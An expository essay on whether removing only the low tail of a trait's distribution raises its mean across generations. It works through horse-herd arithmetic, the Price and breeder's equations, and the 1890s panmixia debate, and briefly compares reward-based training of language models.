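# Whether removing only the low tail of a trait shifts its mean, in evolution and in AI training

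## The question and the terms it needs

Selection often acts on only one end of a trait's range. Wolves catch the slowest members of a herd, and a farmer culls the cows that give the least milk. *One-tail selection* is the removal, or reduced reproduction, of individuals at one end of a trait's distribution, with no selection at the other end. Removing low values raises the average of the individuals that remain. Whether it also raises the average of their descendants, and keeps doing so in each generation, depends on how the trait varies and is inherited. The question arises in evolutionary biology and animal breeding, and more recently in artificial intelligence, because developers train language models by favouring some of a model's outputs over others.

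### Ten horses

Suppose the ten horses in a herd have top speeds of 51, 54, 56, 58, 60, 60, 62, 64, 65 and 70 kilometres per hour. The speeds add up to 600, so the average is 60. Wolves then kill the slowest horse. The other nine speeds add up to 549, so the average rises to 61.

No horse became any faster. The average rose because the number that dropped out of the sum was below the average, and the loss of any other below-average horse would also have raised it (without the horse at 58, say, the average would be about 60.2). So far this is arithmetic. Biology comes in when the nine survivors breed. Their foals, once grown, might average 61, or 60, or something in between. And if wolves come back for the slowest horses in every generation, the average might climb for a very long time or stop after a few steps. That makes three questions:

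- Is the average of the survivors higher than the average of the whole herd before the wolves came?
- Is the average of the next generation, before wolves have thinned it, higher than the average of this generation was before the wolves came?
- If wolves take the slowest horses in every generation, does the average keep rising?

The answer can be yes at the top of this list and no at the bottom. The survivors of the ten are faster on average, whatever the cause of their speed. But if the horses differ only because some of them had better pasture as foals, slow and fast parents will have equally fast offspring, and the next generation, on the same mix of pastures, will average 60 again. In lecture notes on population genetics, Walsh (2016) gives the general rule that when almost none of the difference between parents reappears in their offspring, the next generation's average hardly moves,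 however strong the selection.

A higher mean in the next generation does not guarantee that the mean will keep rising. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* describes gains that pass stably to later generations and can compound as long as selection stays constant. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* describes the change after one generation as reasonably predictable in a wide variety of settings, but the change after many generations as much less predictable, because the genetic variation that selection acts on also changes over that time.

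There may be herds in which the slow die in every generation and the average speed never changes. *Panmixia and Natural Selection*, an 1894 letter to *Nature* by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, describes the half-wild horses of Circassia, in the Caucasus. Wolves and violent weather weed out the slower and less hardy horses, so the survivors must be a little better on average than all the horses born. Yet Wallace held that the average of the survivors and the average of all horses born both stay practically constant while the environment does. He had no measured speeds and was reasoning from what he knew of the horses' lives, so his example doesn't establish that this happened, only that the deaths of slow horses need not make the herd faster over generations.

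### Trait, distribution, tail

A *trait* is any characteristic that an observer can measure or score in each individual, such as weight, colour or milk yield. The trait here is top speed. Biologists also use the word *phenotype* for an organism's characteristics, as distinct from its genes.

The *distribution* of a trait is how many individuals have each value. In the herd, most speeds lie between 56 and 65 km/h, with a few further out. The *mean* is the average, which is 60 km/h here. Two herds with the same mean can differ in how spread out their speeds are. The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, which is roughly the typical distance of an individual from the mean, with extra weight given to individuals far from it. For the ten horses it is about 5.3 km/h. It falls to about 4.6 km/h after the wolves take the slowest horse, because the herd has lost one of its two most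 extreme members.

The standard deviation also gives a scale for judging changes in the mean. A rise of 1 km/h is about a fifth of a standard deviation in this herd, but it would be a large change in a herd whose members all ran at nearly the same speed. If they all ran at exactly the same speed, no cull could raise the mean. How far a cull moves the mean depends on this spread and on how much of the herd it removes.

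A *tail* is one of the thin ends of a distribution. The horse at 51 is in the low tail of this herd and the horse at 70 is in the high tail. A tail has no natural starting point, so anyone who speaks of removing the low tail has to say where the cutoff is.

### Fitness and the kinds of selection

In biology, *fitness* refers to reproduction, not to strength and health as in ordinary speech. For its simplest model, LibreTexts defines fitness as the probability that an individual survives to reproduce. The number of offspring also matters, so an animal can have low fitness without dying young. Suppose the slowest horse escapes the wolves but leaves half as many foals as each of the others. If we count that horse as half a parent, the parents' mean speed is about 60.5, roughly halfway between the herd's mean with that horse and its mean without it.

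Under one-tail selection, fitness is low on one side of a threshold and constant on the other. If the wolves can catch any horse slower than 53 km/h and no horse faster than that, a horse that runs at 54 km/h is as safe as one that runs at 70, so speed beyond the threshold brings no advantage.

A breeder may instead select only the best animals. Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection*, from a genetics textbook, gives a hypothetical example of a dairy herd that averages 80 litres of milk and a farmer who breeds only from cows that average 120, which is 40 litres above the herd. The farmer excludes the merely good cows along with the poor ones, whereas the wolves let every tolerably fast horse through.

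Both are cases of *directional selection*, which is selection that moves the mean one way within a generation. The term is broader than one-tail selection, since it also covers herds in which every extra kilometre per hour makes a horse a little safer, even among the fastest. Directional selection can also lower the mean. Wallace reported that when farmers take large lowland breeds of sheep, cattle and horses to bleak mountain country, the animals get smaller over the generations because only the smaller and hardier ones survive the winter. The mean size of the survivors is therefore lower than that of all the animals born.

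*Stabilising selection* works against both extremes. Frozen Evolution's *Stabilizing selection removes individuals with extreme values of a trait* explains that it usually leaves the mean unchanged and makes the distribution much narrower. If wolves take the herd's 51 km/h horse and the 70 km/h horse dies after breaking a leg at full gallop, the remaining eight average 59.9 km/h, almost the same as the original ten, while the standard deviation falls from about 5.3 to about 3.6. Wallace used colour as his example. Kites killed off white pigeons in France and Germany, and sea-eagles killed off black fowls on the coast of Ireland. He thought it probable that in many species predators keep colour near an inconspicuous middle tint by taking individuals that are much lighter or darker.

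An observer who watches only the wolves would call both versions of the story one-tail selection. Whether that is correct depends on the broken leg, which happens at the other end of the herd. So a claim that selection is one-tailed always includes a claim about the individuals that nobody saw being chased.

### From one generation to the next

The *selection differential* is the mean of those selected minus the mean of the whole group before selection. It is 61 minus 60, or 1 km/h, for the ten horses and 40 litres for the dairy herd.

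Wallace's letter uses two terms for the same comparison in nature. The *birth-mean* is the mean of a trait among all who are born, and the *survival-mean* is its mean among those who survive selection in the same generation. In the herd, the birth-mean is 60 and the survival-mean is 61. If all survivors leave equal numbers of offspring, the difference between these means is the selection differential.

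The "birth-mean" is the average speed that all the foals of a generation would reach as adults if none died first, not their speed as newborns. LibreTexts similarly suggests that it may be easier to think of the mean before selection as the mean there would have been without selection, since individuals die at every stage of life and the figure is hard to measure directly.

Wallace suggested a way to estimate the difference between birth-mean and survival-mean. Many young birds set out on their first migration in autumn and, he believed, very few return, so most of the birds that arrive in early summer are old ones that have made the journey before. He proposed that observers collect several hundred birds just before the autumn departure and compare the young with the old in weight, total length and wing length. The comparison would presumably show how much of the difference between the two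 means is due to migration. The method only works for traits that don't change with age. If wings keep growing after the first autumn, old birds will have longer wings than young ones even when migration kills at random.

The *response* to selection is the change in birth-mean from one generation to the next that results from selection. Suppose the nine surviving horses have foals that grow up to average 60.5 kilometres per hour. The parents' whole generation averaged 60 before the wolves came, so the response is a gain of half a kilometre per hour. Comparing the foals only with their parents, who averaged 61, would wrongly suggest that the herd was getting slower.

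In the simple model that breeders use, *heritability* is the share of the selection differential that appears in the offspring as the response. The survivors averaged 1 km/h faster than their generation and the foals kept half of that, so the heritability of speed in this herd is one half. The foals would average 61 km/h if heritability were one, and 60 if it were zero, as in the herd where pasture makes all the difference. Heritability concerns differences between individuals. Horses have four legs because of their genes, but if every horse in a herd has four legs, there is no difference in leg number to select on or for foals to inherit.

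According to LibreTexts, natural selection occurs when individuals vary in a trait and their survival and reproduction depend on it. For natural selection to produce evolution, the variation must also be heritable.

### Drift means random change

In genetics, *drift* is random change in the genetic make-up of a population. Suppose that lightning, instead of wolves, kills one of the ten horses, and that each is equally likely to be struck, whatever its speed. The mean rises to 61 if the slowest horse dies, as it did with the wolves, and falls to 58.9 if the fastest dies. Averaged over all ten possible strikes, the mean stays at 60. In so small a herd, one winter's figures therefore aren't enough to tell selection from luck. Figures from many winters are, because wolves shift the mean in the same direction every time, while lightning can shift it either way.

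LibreTexts describes a fossil lake bed in Nevada whose yearly layers of sediment hold thousands of fossil sticklebacks, a small spiny fish. After the fish arrived, the mean number of bones supporting the spines on their backs moved quickly to a new value, then fluctuated around it for a long time. If the best number of bones stayed the same throughout, drift moved the mean away from that value and selection brought it back each time.

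In ordinary English, "drift" means almost the opposite, a slow movement in one direction. Here, *sustained shift* means a change of the mean in one direction over many generations or rounds of training.

### Training by reward

A language model is a computer program that takes in a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to each possible reply, or output. It then draws one output according to those probabilities. The model's *policy* is the full set of these probabilities for every prompt. In training by reward, the model produces several outputs and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the *reward*. For an arithmetic problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted model. The "population" here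 is the model's possible outputs, each weighted by its probability. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) sets up the comparison this way, treating each pair of prompt and output as one member of the population. A trait is then anything an observer can score in an output, such as its length or its readiness to agree with the user, whether or not it affects the reward. Outputs do not reproduce, so the adjusted model's outputs stand in for the next generation, and how good a substitute they are depends on how the training program adjusts the model.

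## How far the mean moves in one generation

Removing some members of a group follows the same arithmetic whether the group is made up of horses or model outputs. They differ in how one generation then gives rise to the next.

### Why the mean of the survivors rises

Take any group and any cut-off that has some members below it and some above it. Call the fraction below it q. The mean of the whole group is a weighted average of two smaller means:

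whole mean = q × (mean of those below) + (1 − q) × (mean of those above)

The population mean is a weighted average of the mean above the cut-off and the mean below it, so it lies between them. Everyone above the cut-off has a higher value than anyone below, so the mean of those above is higher than the population mean. If we remove everyone below the cut-off, the mean must rise. This holds for a distribution of any shape, including one that is lopsided or has two peaks, and for a population as small as ten.

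Subtracting the whole mean from the mean of those above also gives the size of the rise, which is the selection differential:

S = q × (mean of those above − mean of those below)

For the ten horses, S is a tenth of the gap between the survivors' mean of 61 km/h and the slowest horse's speed of 51 km/h, or 1 km/h. If the slowest horse had been lame and run at only 31 km/h, its death would have raised the mean by 3 km/h, from 58 to 61, even though the same nine horses would have survived.

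S has an upper limit, because a wide gap between the two groups also widens the spread of the whole group. The gap contributes q(1 − q) × gap² to the *variance* (the square of the standard deviation σ), and that can't exceed the total variance, so S is never larger than σ√(q/(1 − q)). For q = 10% the limit is a third of a standard deviation, so removing the lowest tenth can't move the mean further than that for any trait in any population.

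Real wolves may not keep to a sharp cut-off, but the conclusion survives as long as fitness never falls as the trait rises. To show it we need the *covariance* of fitness and the trait, which is the average over the group of (fitness − mean fitness) × (trait − mean trait). It is positive when individuals with higher values tend to have higher fitness. Writing w for fitness, x for the trait and a bar for a mean,

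S = Cov(w, x)/w̄

*Short-term Changes in the Mean* calls this the Robertson–Price identity, after Robertson, who noted it in 1966, and Price, who elaborated it a few years later. The identity also applies to the horse that escapes the wolves but leaves half as many foals as the others. In that case, dividing the covariance of 0.45 by the mean fitness of 0.95 gives S ≈ 0.47 km/h, which is consistent with the parents' mean of about 60.5 km/h.

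Suppose we draw two horses from the herd at random and multiply the difference between their speeds by the difference between their fitnesses, taken in the same order. If fitness never falls as speed rises, the faster horse is at least as fit as the slower one, so the product is never negative. The average of this product over all possible draws is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either. It is zero only if all the horses are equally fast or all are equally fit.

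Fitness in this argument is a horse's expected success, so drift can still lower the mean in any one winter. The argument also gives no guarantee if fitness falls as speed increases anywhere along the range. For example, S was slightly negative in the herd that lost both its slowest and its fastest horse.

### How far it rises for a normal trait

Many traits that depend on a large number of small influences have roughly a *normal distribution*, the symmetrical bell curve. For such a trait the fraction removed fixes S, once we know the standard deviation. Let z be the position of the cut-off, counted in standard deviations from the mean (and so negative if the cut-off lies below the mean), and let φ(z) be the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Then

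S = σφ(z)/(1 − q)

The formula is short because the slope of the bell curve φ at a point x is −xφ(x), so adding up xφ(x) over everything above the cut-off z gives exactly φ(z). Dividing this total by the fraction kept, 1 − q, gives the average.

| Removed | Rise in the mean (S) | Standard deviation of the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 1% | 0.03σ | 0.97σ |
| Lowest 5% | 0.11σ | 0.90σ |
| Lowest 10% | 0.20σ | 0.84σ |
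| Lowest 50% | 0.80σ | 0.60σ |
| Lowest 90% (only the top 10% kept) | 1.75σ | 0.41σ |
| Lowest 5% and highest 5% | 0 | 0.79σ |

The formula assumes a bell curve, and it works well for this herd even though ten horses are too few to form one. The herd's standard deviation is 5.3 km/h, so losing the slowest 10% should raise the mean by 1.04 km/h, and it rose by 1 km/h.

Culling the worst individuals moves a mean much less than breeding only from the best. If a trait follows a bell curve, keeping only the top tenth moves the mean nine times as far as removing the bottom tenth. The curve is symmetrical, so the top tenth averages about 1.755σ above the mean and the bottom tenth averages the same distance below it. The deviations of the whole population sum to zero, so the nine tenths left after culling average 1.755/9, or about 0.195σ, above the original mean.

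S is a poor measure of how strong selection is because it grows with the spread of the trait. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* compares a population in which the top 5% breed, where S is 2.06σ, with one in which the top 25% breed, where S is 1.27σ. If the second population has twice the standard deviation of the first, its S is larger even though selection is weaker. Breeders therefore often divide S by σ and call the result the *selection intensity*, written i. The middle column of the table lists intensities.

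The survivors also vary less than the original group. Dekkers, in *Impact of Selection on Genetic Variance*, shows that selection above a cut-off multiplies the variance by 1 − k, where k = i(i − z). Removing the lowest 10% gives i = 0.195 and z = −1.28, so k is about 0.29 and the variance falls by about 29%. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) gives the general formula for a normal trait cut at both ends, in which the mean moves away from the end that loses the larger fraction.

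The mean can rise without changing the typical individual. Removing the lowest 10% of a bell curve doesn't move the *mode*, the most common value, which is at the peak of the curve. The best individual also stays the same. The median, the value that half the group exceeds, rises by about 0.13σ, less than the mean does. The mode moves only when the cut-off passes the peak, which removes more than half the group.

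### The Price equation

To get from the survivors' mean to their offspring's mean, we need an equation that accounts for everything that can change a mean between generations. Price published one in 1970, and its derivation is only a few lines long.

Give each parent a trait value x and a fitness w, counted as its number of offspring (half of each, if there are two parents). Let its offspring average x + Δx, so that Δx is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. The offspring's mean is the total of their values divided by their number. With E for an average over all potential parents, including those that leave no offspring,

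offspring mean = E(wx)/w̄ + E(wΔx)/w̄

Now subtract the parents' mean before selection, x̄. Since E(wx) − w̄x̄ is the covariance of w and x, the result is

Δx̄ = Cov(w, x)/w̄ + E(wΔx)/w̄

The left side is the change in the mean from one generation to the next. On the right, the covariance part is the *selection term*, which is S again. The other part is the *transmission term*, the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's number of offspring.

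In the herd, the selection term is +1 km/h. The foals averaged 60.5 km/h, 0.5 less than their parents, so the transmission term is −0.5 and the mean rises by 0.5. If the differences in speed between horses were due entirely to pasture, the terms would be +1 and −1 and the mean would stay the same. Removing only the low tail therefore guarantees a positive selection term, but not a rise in the mean.

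Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the transmission term includes everything other than selection, such as lightning and new sources of food. If a wet spring makes every foal 2 km/h faster, the transmission term rises by 2 km/h. The herd then gets faster even if none of the difference in speed between parents is inherited. Seeing wolves take slow horses and the mean speed rise therefore doesn't show that the wolves caused the rise.

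The transmission term can also outweigh selection for as long as both operate. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives the same equation for a population whose offspring mutate, then uses fitness as the trait. The selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness, which can never be negative. Mean fitness can still fall, because most mutations in living things lower fitness.

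Frank quotes the critics Nowak and Highfield, who call this kind of equation the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and warn that people who use it can believe they have built a model when they haven't. Frank agrees that it is a tautology and notes that he had used the word himself. The equation is an identity, true of any two populations whose members can be matched to each other in some way, including sets of model outputs. He argues that it is useful because it separates selection from the other causes of change.

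Both sides can agree on a practical limit, which Karev's *On mathematical theory of selection* credits Lewontin with noticing in 1974: the equation can't by itself predict a trait beyond one generation. To apply it again, we need the covariance in the second generation. That depends on how the foals' speeds are distributed, but the equation gives only their mean. A herd that averages 60.5 km/h may have many foals that wolves can catch, or none. Karev shows that for a large class of models we can overcome this limit if we know the whole starting distribution and how fitness depends on the trait. Otherwise we have to assume something about inheritance.

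### The breeder's equation

The usual assumption is that offspring fall back towards the mean in a fixed proportion. If μ is the birth-mean of the parents' generation, parents with trait value x have offspring that average

μ + h²(x − μ)

where h² is the heritability. (Pearson's name for the value towards which offspring fall back was the focus of regression, and whether it moves when the mean does matters a great deal once selection stops.) With h² = 0.5, parents who run at 64 km/h in a herd that averages 60 have foals that average 62.

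On this assumption the difference between parent and offspring, Δx, is −(1 − h²)(x − μ). Averaging it over the parents, with each counted by its number of offspring, turns x − μ into S, so the transmission term is −(1 − h²)S. Adding the selection term gives the response:

R = S − (1 − h²)S = h²S

This is the *breeder's equation*. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* traces parts of it to Pearson's 1903 writings and its popularity to the animal breeder Lush in 1937.

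With a heritability of one half, culling the lowest 10% raises the mean by R = 0.5 × 0.195σ, or about 0.10σ a generation. In the herd, that is roughly half a kilometre per hour. Breeding only from the top 10% would raise the mean by about 0.88σ.

*Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines an individual's *breeding value* as the expected performance of its offspring, and heritability, the h² in the equation, as the variance of breeding values divided by the variance of the trait. A horse's speed differs from its breeding value because of food, accidents, and combinations of genes that break up when it breeds.

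R = h²S is exact only under conditions that the Price equation doesn't need. The relation between the trait values of parents and offspring has to be a straight line. If it is curved, the mean of the selected parents no longer determines the mean of their offspring. For example, two horses that run at 50 and 70 km/h have the same mean speed as two that both run at 60, but the two groups' foals will have different mean speeds.

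This condition matters especially for one-tail selection, because the response depends on how heredity works in the tail. When breeding values simply add up in the offspring, the argument about weighted averages applies to them too:

R = q × (mean breeding value of those kept − mean breeding value of those removed)

Suppose that the slowest tenth of a large herd of horses are slow because of old leg injuries, while the others differ in speed for inherited reasons. Speed is still fairly heritable across the whole herd. But the injured horses carry, on average, the same genes as the rest, so removing them leaves the mean breeding value unchanged, and R, the change in the mean from one generation to the next, is zero. If the slowest horses are instead slow because of a harmful gene, removing them shifts the mean more than we would expect from the herd's overall heritability.

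The second condition is that anything else that moves offspring off the line must be unrelated to their parents' survival. Suppose some horses live on good pasture and others, equally fast, on bad. If those on good pasture are more likely to survive the winter, and the pasture also makes their foals faster, the foals will be faster than the equation predicts. The mean must also be one that would not have changed without selection, which rules out the wet spring.

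With two sexes, the slopes have to be the same for fathers and mothers. If wolves catch only mares, then S is zero for stallions and the response is half of what it would be if stallions had the same S as mares. Unequal slopes can shift the mean of each sex in the opposite direction to the selection on that sex. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives an example using measured slopes for the number of bristles on the abdomen of fruit flies, where sons resemble their fathers much less than daughters do. If selected fathers have two bristles more than average and selected mothers one fewer, the predicted change is +0.48 bristles in daughters and −0.13 in sons.

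Hill thinks these conditions are formally unrealistic but that the methods work anyway. He reports that plots of offspring against parents are usually close to straight lines, though detailed studies find exceptions. One comparison found wide differences between predicted and actual responses, but he thinks it made too little allowance for sampling error.

### Relative and fixed cut-offs

The 0.10σ shift is for one generation, and the shift in the next depends on whether the cut-off rises with the mean. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (2024), a paper on game theory, distinguishes two kinds of *truncation selection*, or selection by a sharp threshold. In "dependent" truncation, a fixed proportion of the population survives, so the threshold depends on how the population is doing. This can be called a relative cut-off, and a farmer uses one when selling the worst tenth of the cows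 each year. In "independent" truncation, the threshold is a set value. This can be called a fixed cut-off, such as selling every cow that gives less than 60 litres.

Whether wolves apply a relative or a fixed cut-off depends on what limits them. If a pack needs a certain number of horses to survive the winter and takes the slowest, the cut-off is close to relative. If the pack can catch only horses slower than 53 km/h, the cut-off is fixed, at least until the wolves get faster too.

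In the table below, both cases start with the same cull of the lowest 10% and a heritability of one half. The trait is assumed to be normally distributed, with the same standard deviation in every generation.

| Generations of selection | Total rise, relative cut-off | Total rise, fixed cut-off | Share below the fixed cut-off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10σ | 0.10σ | 8.4% |
| 10 | 0.98σ | 0.60σ | 3.0% |
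| 28 | 2.73σ | 1.01σ | 1.1% |
| 50 | 4.88σ | 1.25σ | 0.6% |
| 100 | 9.75σ | 1.53σ | 0.2% |

With the relative cut-off, z stays at −1.28 and S at 0.195σ in every generation, however far the mean has moved. With the fixed cut-off, fewer individuals fall below the cut-off as the mean rises. Once the mean has risen by one standard deviation, the cut-off is 2.28 standard deviations below it instead of 1.28, only about 1.1% of the population falls below the cut-off, and S has dropped from 0.195σ to about 0.03σ. The mean takes 28 generations to rise that far, compared with 11 under the relative cut-off, and about 70 more to rise another half a standard deviation. On these assumptions, the shift per generation never quite reaches zero, but by then it is negligible for most purposes.

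The last figure for the relative cut-off would put the herd's average speed at about 112 km/h. It shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because S stays constant only while variation lasts, and selection itself reduces variation in two ways, one longer-lasting than the other.

The *Bulmer effect* modestly reduces the response if the cull continues. Selected parents are more alike than their generation was, so their families differ less from one another. Selection doesn't affect the shuffling of genes within each family, which supplies about half of the genetic variance in the offspring. By Dekkers's rule, a 10% cull with a heritability of one half lowers the genetic variance by about 14% among the parents and about 7% among their offspring. With continued culling, the loss of variance settles within a few generations at about 12%, and the response at 0.089σ instead of 0.098σ. In *Linkage disequilibrium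 and genetic variability*, Bulmer (1974) describes the change in variance as temporary and rapidly reversed when selection stops.

The other is the slow replacement of some gene variants by others, a change that remains when selection stops. Kimura and Crow (1978), in *Effect of overall phenotypic selection on genetic change at individual loci*, showed that when selection acts on a normally distributed trait, a variant's advantage is its average effect on the trait multiplied by S/σ². A variant that makes a horse faster by a hundredth of a standard deviation gains an advantage of about 0.2% from a 10% cull. If thousands of such variants affect the trait, the mean can move a long way before any of them becomes much more common, whereas selection soon uses up the variation if it comes from three or four variants with large effects.

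Breeders often use the *infinitesimal model*, which assumes infinitely many genes, each with a vanishingly small effect. Hill calls it practical but biologically unrealistic. He and his colleagues tested its predictions on selected lines of mice and found a rather poor fit for food intake in one line, but an excellent fit for fatness in another, where it had changed fourfold. *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* points out that breeding values that were normally distributed before the first round of selection are no longer so after it. This may have little effect on the predictions when there are very many genes, but the error can matter when the number is limited.

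The effect of either cut-off depends on how the next generation gets its variation. In Karev's model, every individual leaves exact copies of itself, so no new variation arises. He removes the upper tail at a fixed value. By symmetry, removing the lower tail at a fixed value would raise the mean in the first round and never again. If the ten horses could copy themselves and wolves caught everything slower than 53 km/h, the mean would go from 60 to 61 and stay there, because no copy would be slow enough to catch. A relative cut-off would keep removing the slowest kind each round until every horse ran at 70. The mean couldn't go past 70, because no horse in the original herd was faster.

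At the other extreme, *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* treats repeated fine-tuning of a model on its own selected output as selection on a population. Each round adds the same amount of new random variation. If selection removes a fixed proportion from each end, with the larger cut at the bottom, the spread settles at a constant value and the mean eventually rises by the same amount every round, without limit. Horses fall between these extremes. Breeding refills the low tail every generation, so a fixed cut-off still removes a few horses, but selection can deplete the genetic variation that breeding draws on.

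Once the mean has risen by one standard deviation, a fixed cut-off raises it by about 0.015σ a generation, or 0.08 km/h in the herd. A small opposing pressure, such as slightly lower fertility among the fastest mares, would be enough to cancel that.

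## What happens when the removal stops: the panmixia dispute of the 1890s

If the wolves disappear, slow horses live and breed along with the rest, so the average adult is slower than before. Naturalists of the late nineteenth century disagreed about how far such a decline would go and whether it would end. They used the German biologist August Weismann's term *panmixia* for the interbreeding of all individuals once selection on a trait has stopped, and often for the supposed effect on the trait as well.

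Their examples were organs that had lost their use. Farmyard ducks fly less than wild ducks and have smaller wing bones. Many animals that live in caves are blind. Darwin explained such cases largely by the inherited effects of disuse. He thought that an organ shrinks when a parent doesn't use it, and that the offspring inherit some of the shrinkage. Weismann denied that offspring inherit such changes, so he needed another explanation, and the end of selection seemed to be one.

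In *Darwin, and After Darwin* (1916 printing), a book he left unfinished when he died in 1894, the British physiologist George John Romanes explained why the size of the effect mattered. If the end of selection alone can shrink an organ by 10 or 12%, he wrote, it destroys nearly all of Darwin's direct evidence that the effects of disuse are inherited, because the losses Darwin measured in domestic animals were mostly modest. If it can shrink an organ by only 5%, Darwin's evidence stands.

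### Romanes's argument of 1874

In the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), Darwin had already written that disuse could hardly go on shrinking an organ that had stopped working, and that he couldn't give the further explanation that was needed. He reasoned that if every part of the body tended to vary more towards smaller size than towards larger, a useless organ would shrink and finally vanish, because selection would no longer check the smaller variations. But he had no proof that parts do vary this way.

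Romanes thought that the end of selection might be enough by itself to shrink a useless part. In *Rudimentary Organs*, an 1874 article in *Nature*, he proposed it as a second cause, in addition to one that Darwin had published the year before. Darwin had suggested that poor living conditions stunt a useless part in some individuals, and that interbreeding then lowers its average size throughout the species.

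He explained this more fully that summer in a letter to Darwin (*From G. J. Romanes 10 July 1874*, Darwin Correspondence Project). One of his examples was the bat's wing. Selection has kept the wing at its present size by removing bats whose wings are too small. Small differences in wing size must still arise, because otherwise selection could not enlarge the wing if a larger one became useful. So if selection stopped for a long time, Romanes argued, more bats would have wings below the present size than above it, and the average would fall.

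The letter also gives a case that disuse can't explain. Some mammals have a bony knob behind the jaw joint that stops the jaw from slipping backwards as they chew. The strains on this knob are never frequent or great, so exercise can hardly have built it up. Selection could have, because a wild animal with a dislocated jaw starves. Humans have only a small remnant of the knob, and lack of exercise didn't shrink it if exercise never enlarged it.

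Romanes's measurements were less convincing than his anatomy. He estimated that the end of selection could account for a loss of at most 20 to 25%, and noted that nearly all the figures in Darwin's tables for domestic rabbits and fowls fell within that limit. There were four exceptions. The brain of an Angora rabbit was 46% too small, and Romanes suggested that breeders might have admired its narrow skull. The breastbone of a silk fowl was 34% too shallow, which he put down to chance. He left the light wing bones of two other fowls out of the calculation. Because he explained away each exception separately, the limit was hardly a test. The tables also fitted the view that disuse had caused the reductions, and Romanes conceded this by asking Spencer, for whom he had written the longer part of the letter, only to suspend judgement.

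Darwin marked several passages and pencilled a remark in the margin about a tendency "to vary about the mean". The remark is too brief to show whether he was objecting to the argument or thinking of how Romanes might defend it.

### Do larger and smaller variations cancel?

The philosopher Herbert Spencer, who believed that the effects of disuse are inherited, published an objection in 1893. Some individuals are born with a larger organ than average and others with a smaller one. Spencer argued that if selection no longer favours either kind, they interbreed, the differences cancel and the average stays the same.

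The ten horses partly support this. Four of them are slower than 60 km/h, two run at exactly 60 and four are faster, and the differences from 60 add up to zero. If all ten breed, mixing them does not lower the next generation's average below 60. But 60 is the birth-mean. While the wolves were hunting, the surviving adults averaged 61, and six of the ten horses are slower than that while four are faster. Once all ten survive, the adult average falls to 60.

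Romanes's reply rested on this difference. He argued that variations may well balance around the birth-mean, but selection had been holding the adults at a higher survival-mean, and the fall starts from that higher mean. He had made the same case in 1890 against the zoologist E. Ray Lankester, who insisted in *Nature* that the end of selection is only a condition and can't shrink anything. Lankester thought some active cause had to favour smaller organs, such as the saving of nourishment, which naturalists called "economy of growth". As Romanes tells it, Lankester eventually agreed that if a useful organ's birth-mean is below its survival-mean, the organ will degenerate once it becomes useless, through the withdrawal of selection alone.

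Spencer and Romanes were therefore right about different averages. The first fall doesn't depend on heredity, because it happens in the generation that the wolves spare. But Spencer's cancellation limits it. Once the adults average 60, the four slower horses balance the four faster ones again, so the argument for the fall from 61 gives no reason to expect a further fall.

### How large is the fall?

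The naturalists gave very different estimates of how much of an organ could disappear solely because selection stopped. Wallace gave his in an 1892 letter to the zoologist Edward Poulton, and the other three are in Romanes's book.

| | Loss | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Conwy Lloyd Morgan, zoologist and psychologist | 3–5% | The organ stays at the birth-mean |
| Wallace, for the wings of swallows | 5–10% | The organ stays at the birth-mean |
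| Romanes | 10–20% | The organ shrinks further as heredity weakens |
| Weismann | 95–100% | The organ disappears |

Wallace asked Poulton to imagine examining every swallow that had reached maturity in the past century. Many would have died because their wings were too small, badly shaped or weakly muscled. The average of them all might be 5 or 10% below the average of the birds that become parents in any one year. Panmixia alone could bring the wings down to the average of all the mature birds, but no lower. Likewise, the sight of animals that entered a dark cave would fall only to the average of all those born in, say, the century before, which is still far from blindness. Any further loss would need economy of growth, which Wallace counted as a form of selection, or the inherited effects of disuse.

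None of the four had measured a survival-mean and a birth-mean, but the formula for a normal trait shows roughly what their guesses require. The first fall equals the selection differential, S. Suppose a trait's standard deviation is 5% of its mean. For the survivors to average 5% more than all those born, S has to be one standard deviation, which means selection has to remove the lowest 62% in every generation. A gap of 10% would require removing the lowest 94%, and a gap of 20% would require removing all but about one individual in 12,000.

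These requirements are easier to meet if the trait varies more. With a standard deviation of 20% of the mean, removing the lowest 62% gives a gap of 20%. But selection would still have to remove individuals strictly in order of this one trait, and swallows die for many reasons unrelated to their wings. Removing the slowest tenth of the herd made a difference of 1 km/h, or 1.7%. Lloyd Morgan called 5% "a very liberal estimate", and for a trait that varies little he was probably right.

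No realistic gap between the two means accounts for Weismann's figure of a 95% loss, so he needed the decline to continue long after the first fall. Romanes accused him of overlooking this. In his essays Weismann argued that selection would complete the loss, because even a useless remnant takes up room and nourishment that other organs could use. Romanes replied that such selection is strongest at the start. An organ that makes up a hundredth of an animal's body may be a real burden. When it has shrunk to a thousandth, slight differences in its size can hardly decide whether the animal lives or dies, and it still has a long way to go before it vanishes.

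Early in 1890 Weismann wrote instead that useless organs must finally disappear through panmixia alone. Romanes welcomed the change because he took it as a surrender. Weismann held that the hereditary material is extremely stable, but Romanes couldn't see how an organ could vanish without selection unless heredity itself wore out.

### Does the birth-mean go on sinking?

Romanes himself thought that heredity wears out. He treated it as a force that selection maintains. In his account, when selection on an organ ends, the organ first shrinks by 10 or 20%, and then the force weakens over a long period until the organ is gone. Parts that a species acquired recently would disappear first, because their heredity had had less time to become established. This seemed to him to fit the great age of some useless remnants, which are often relics of organs that whole classes of animals once used.

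Lloyd Morgan doubted that the decline would continue after the first fall. He argued that selection had stopped every bird with poor wings from passing them on for hundreds of generations, so it should have bred out any tendency to produce poor wings. If a strong tendency to deteriorate remained, it needed an explanation.

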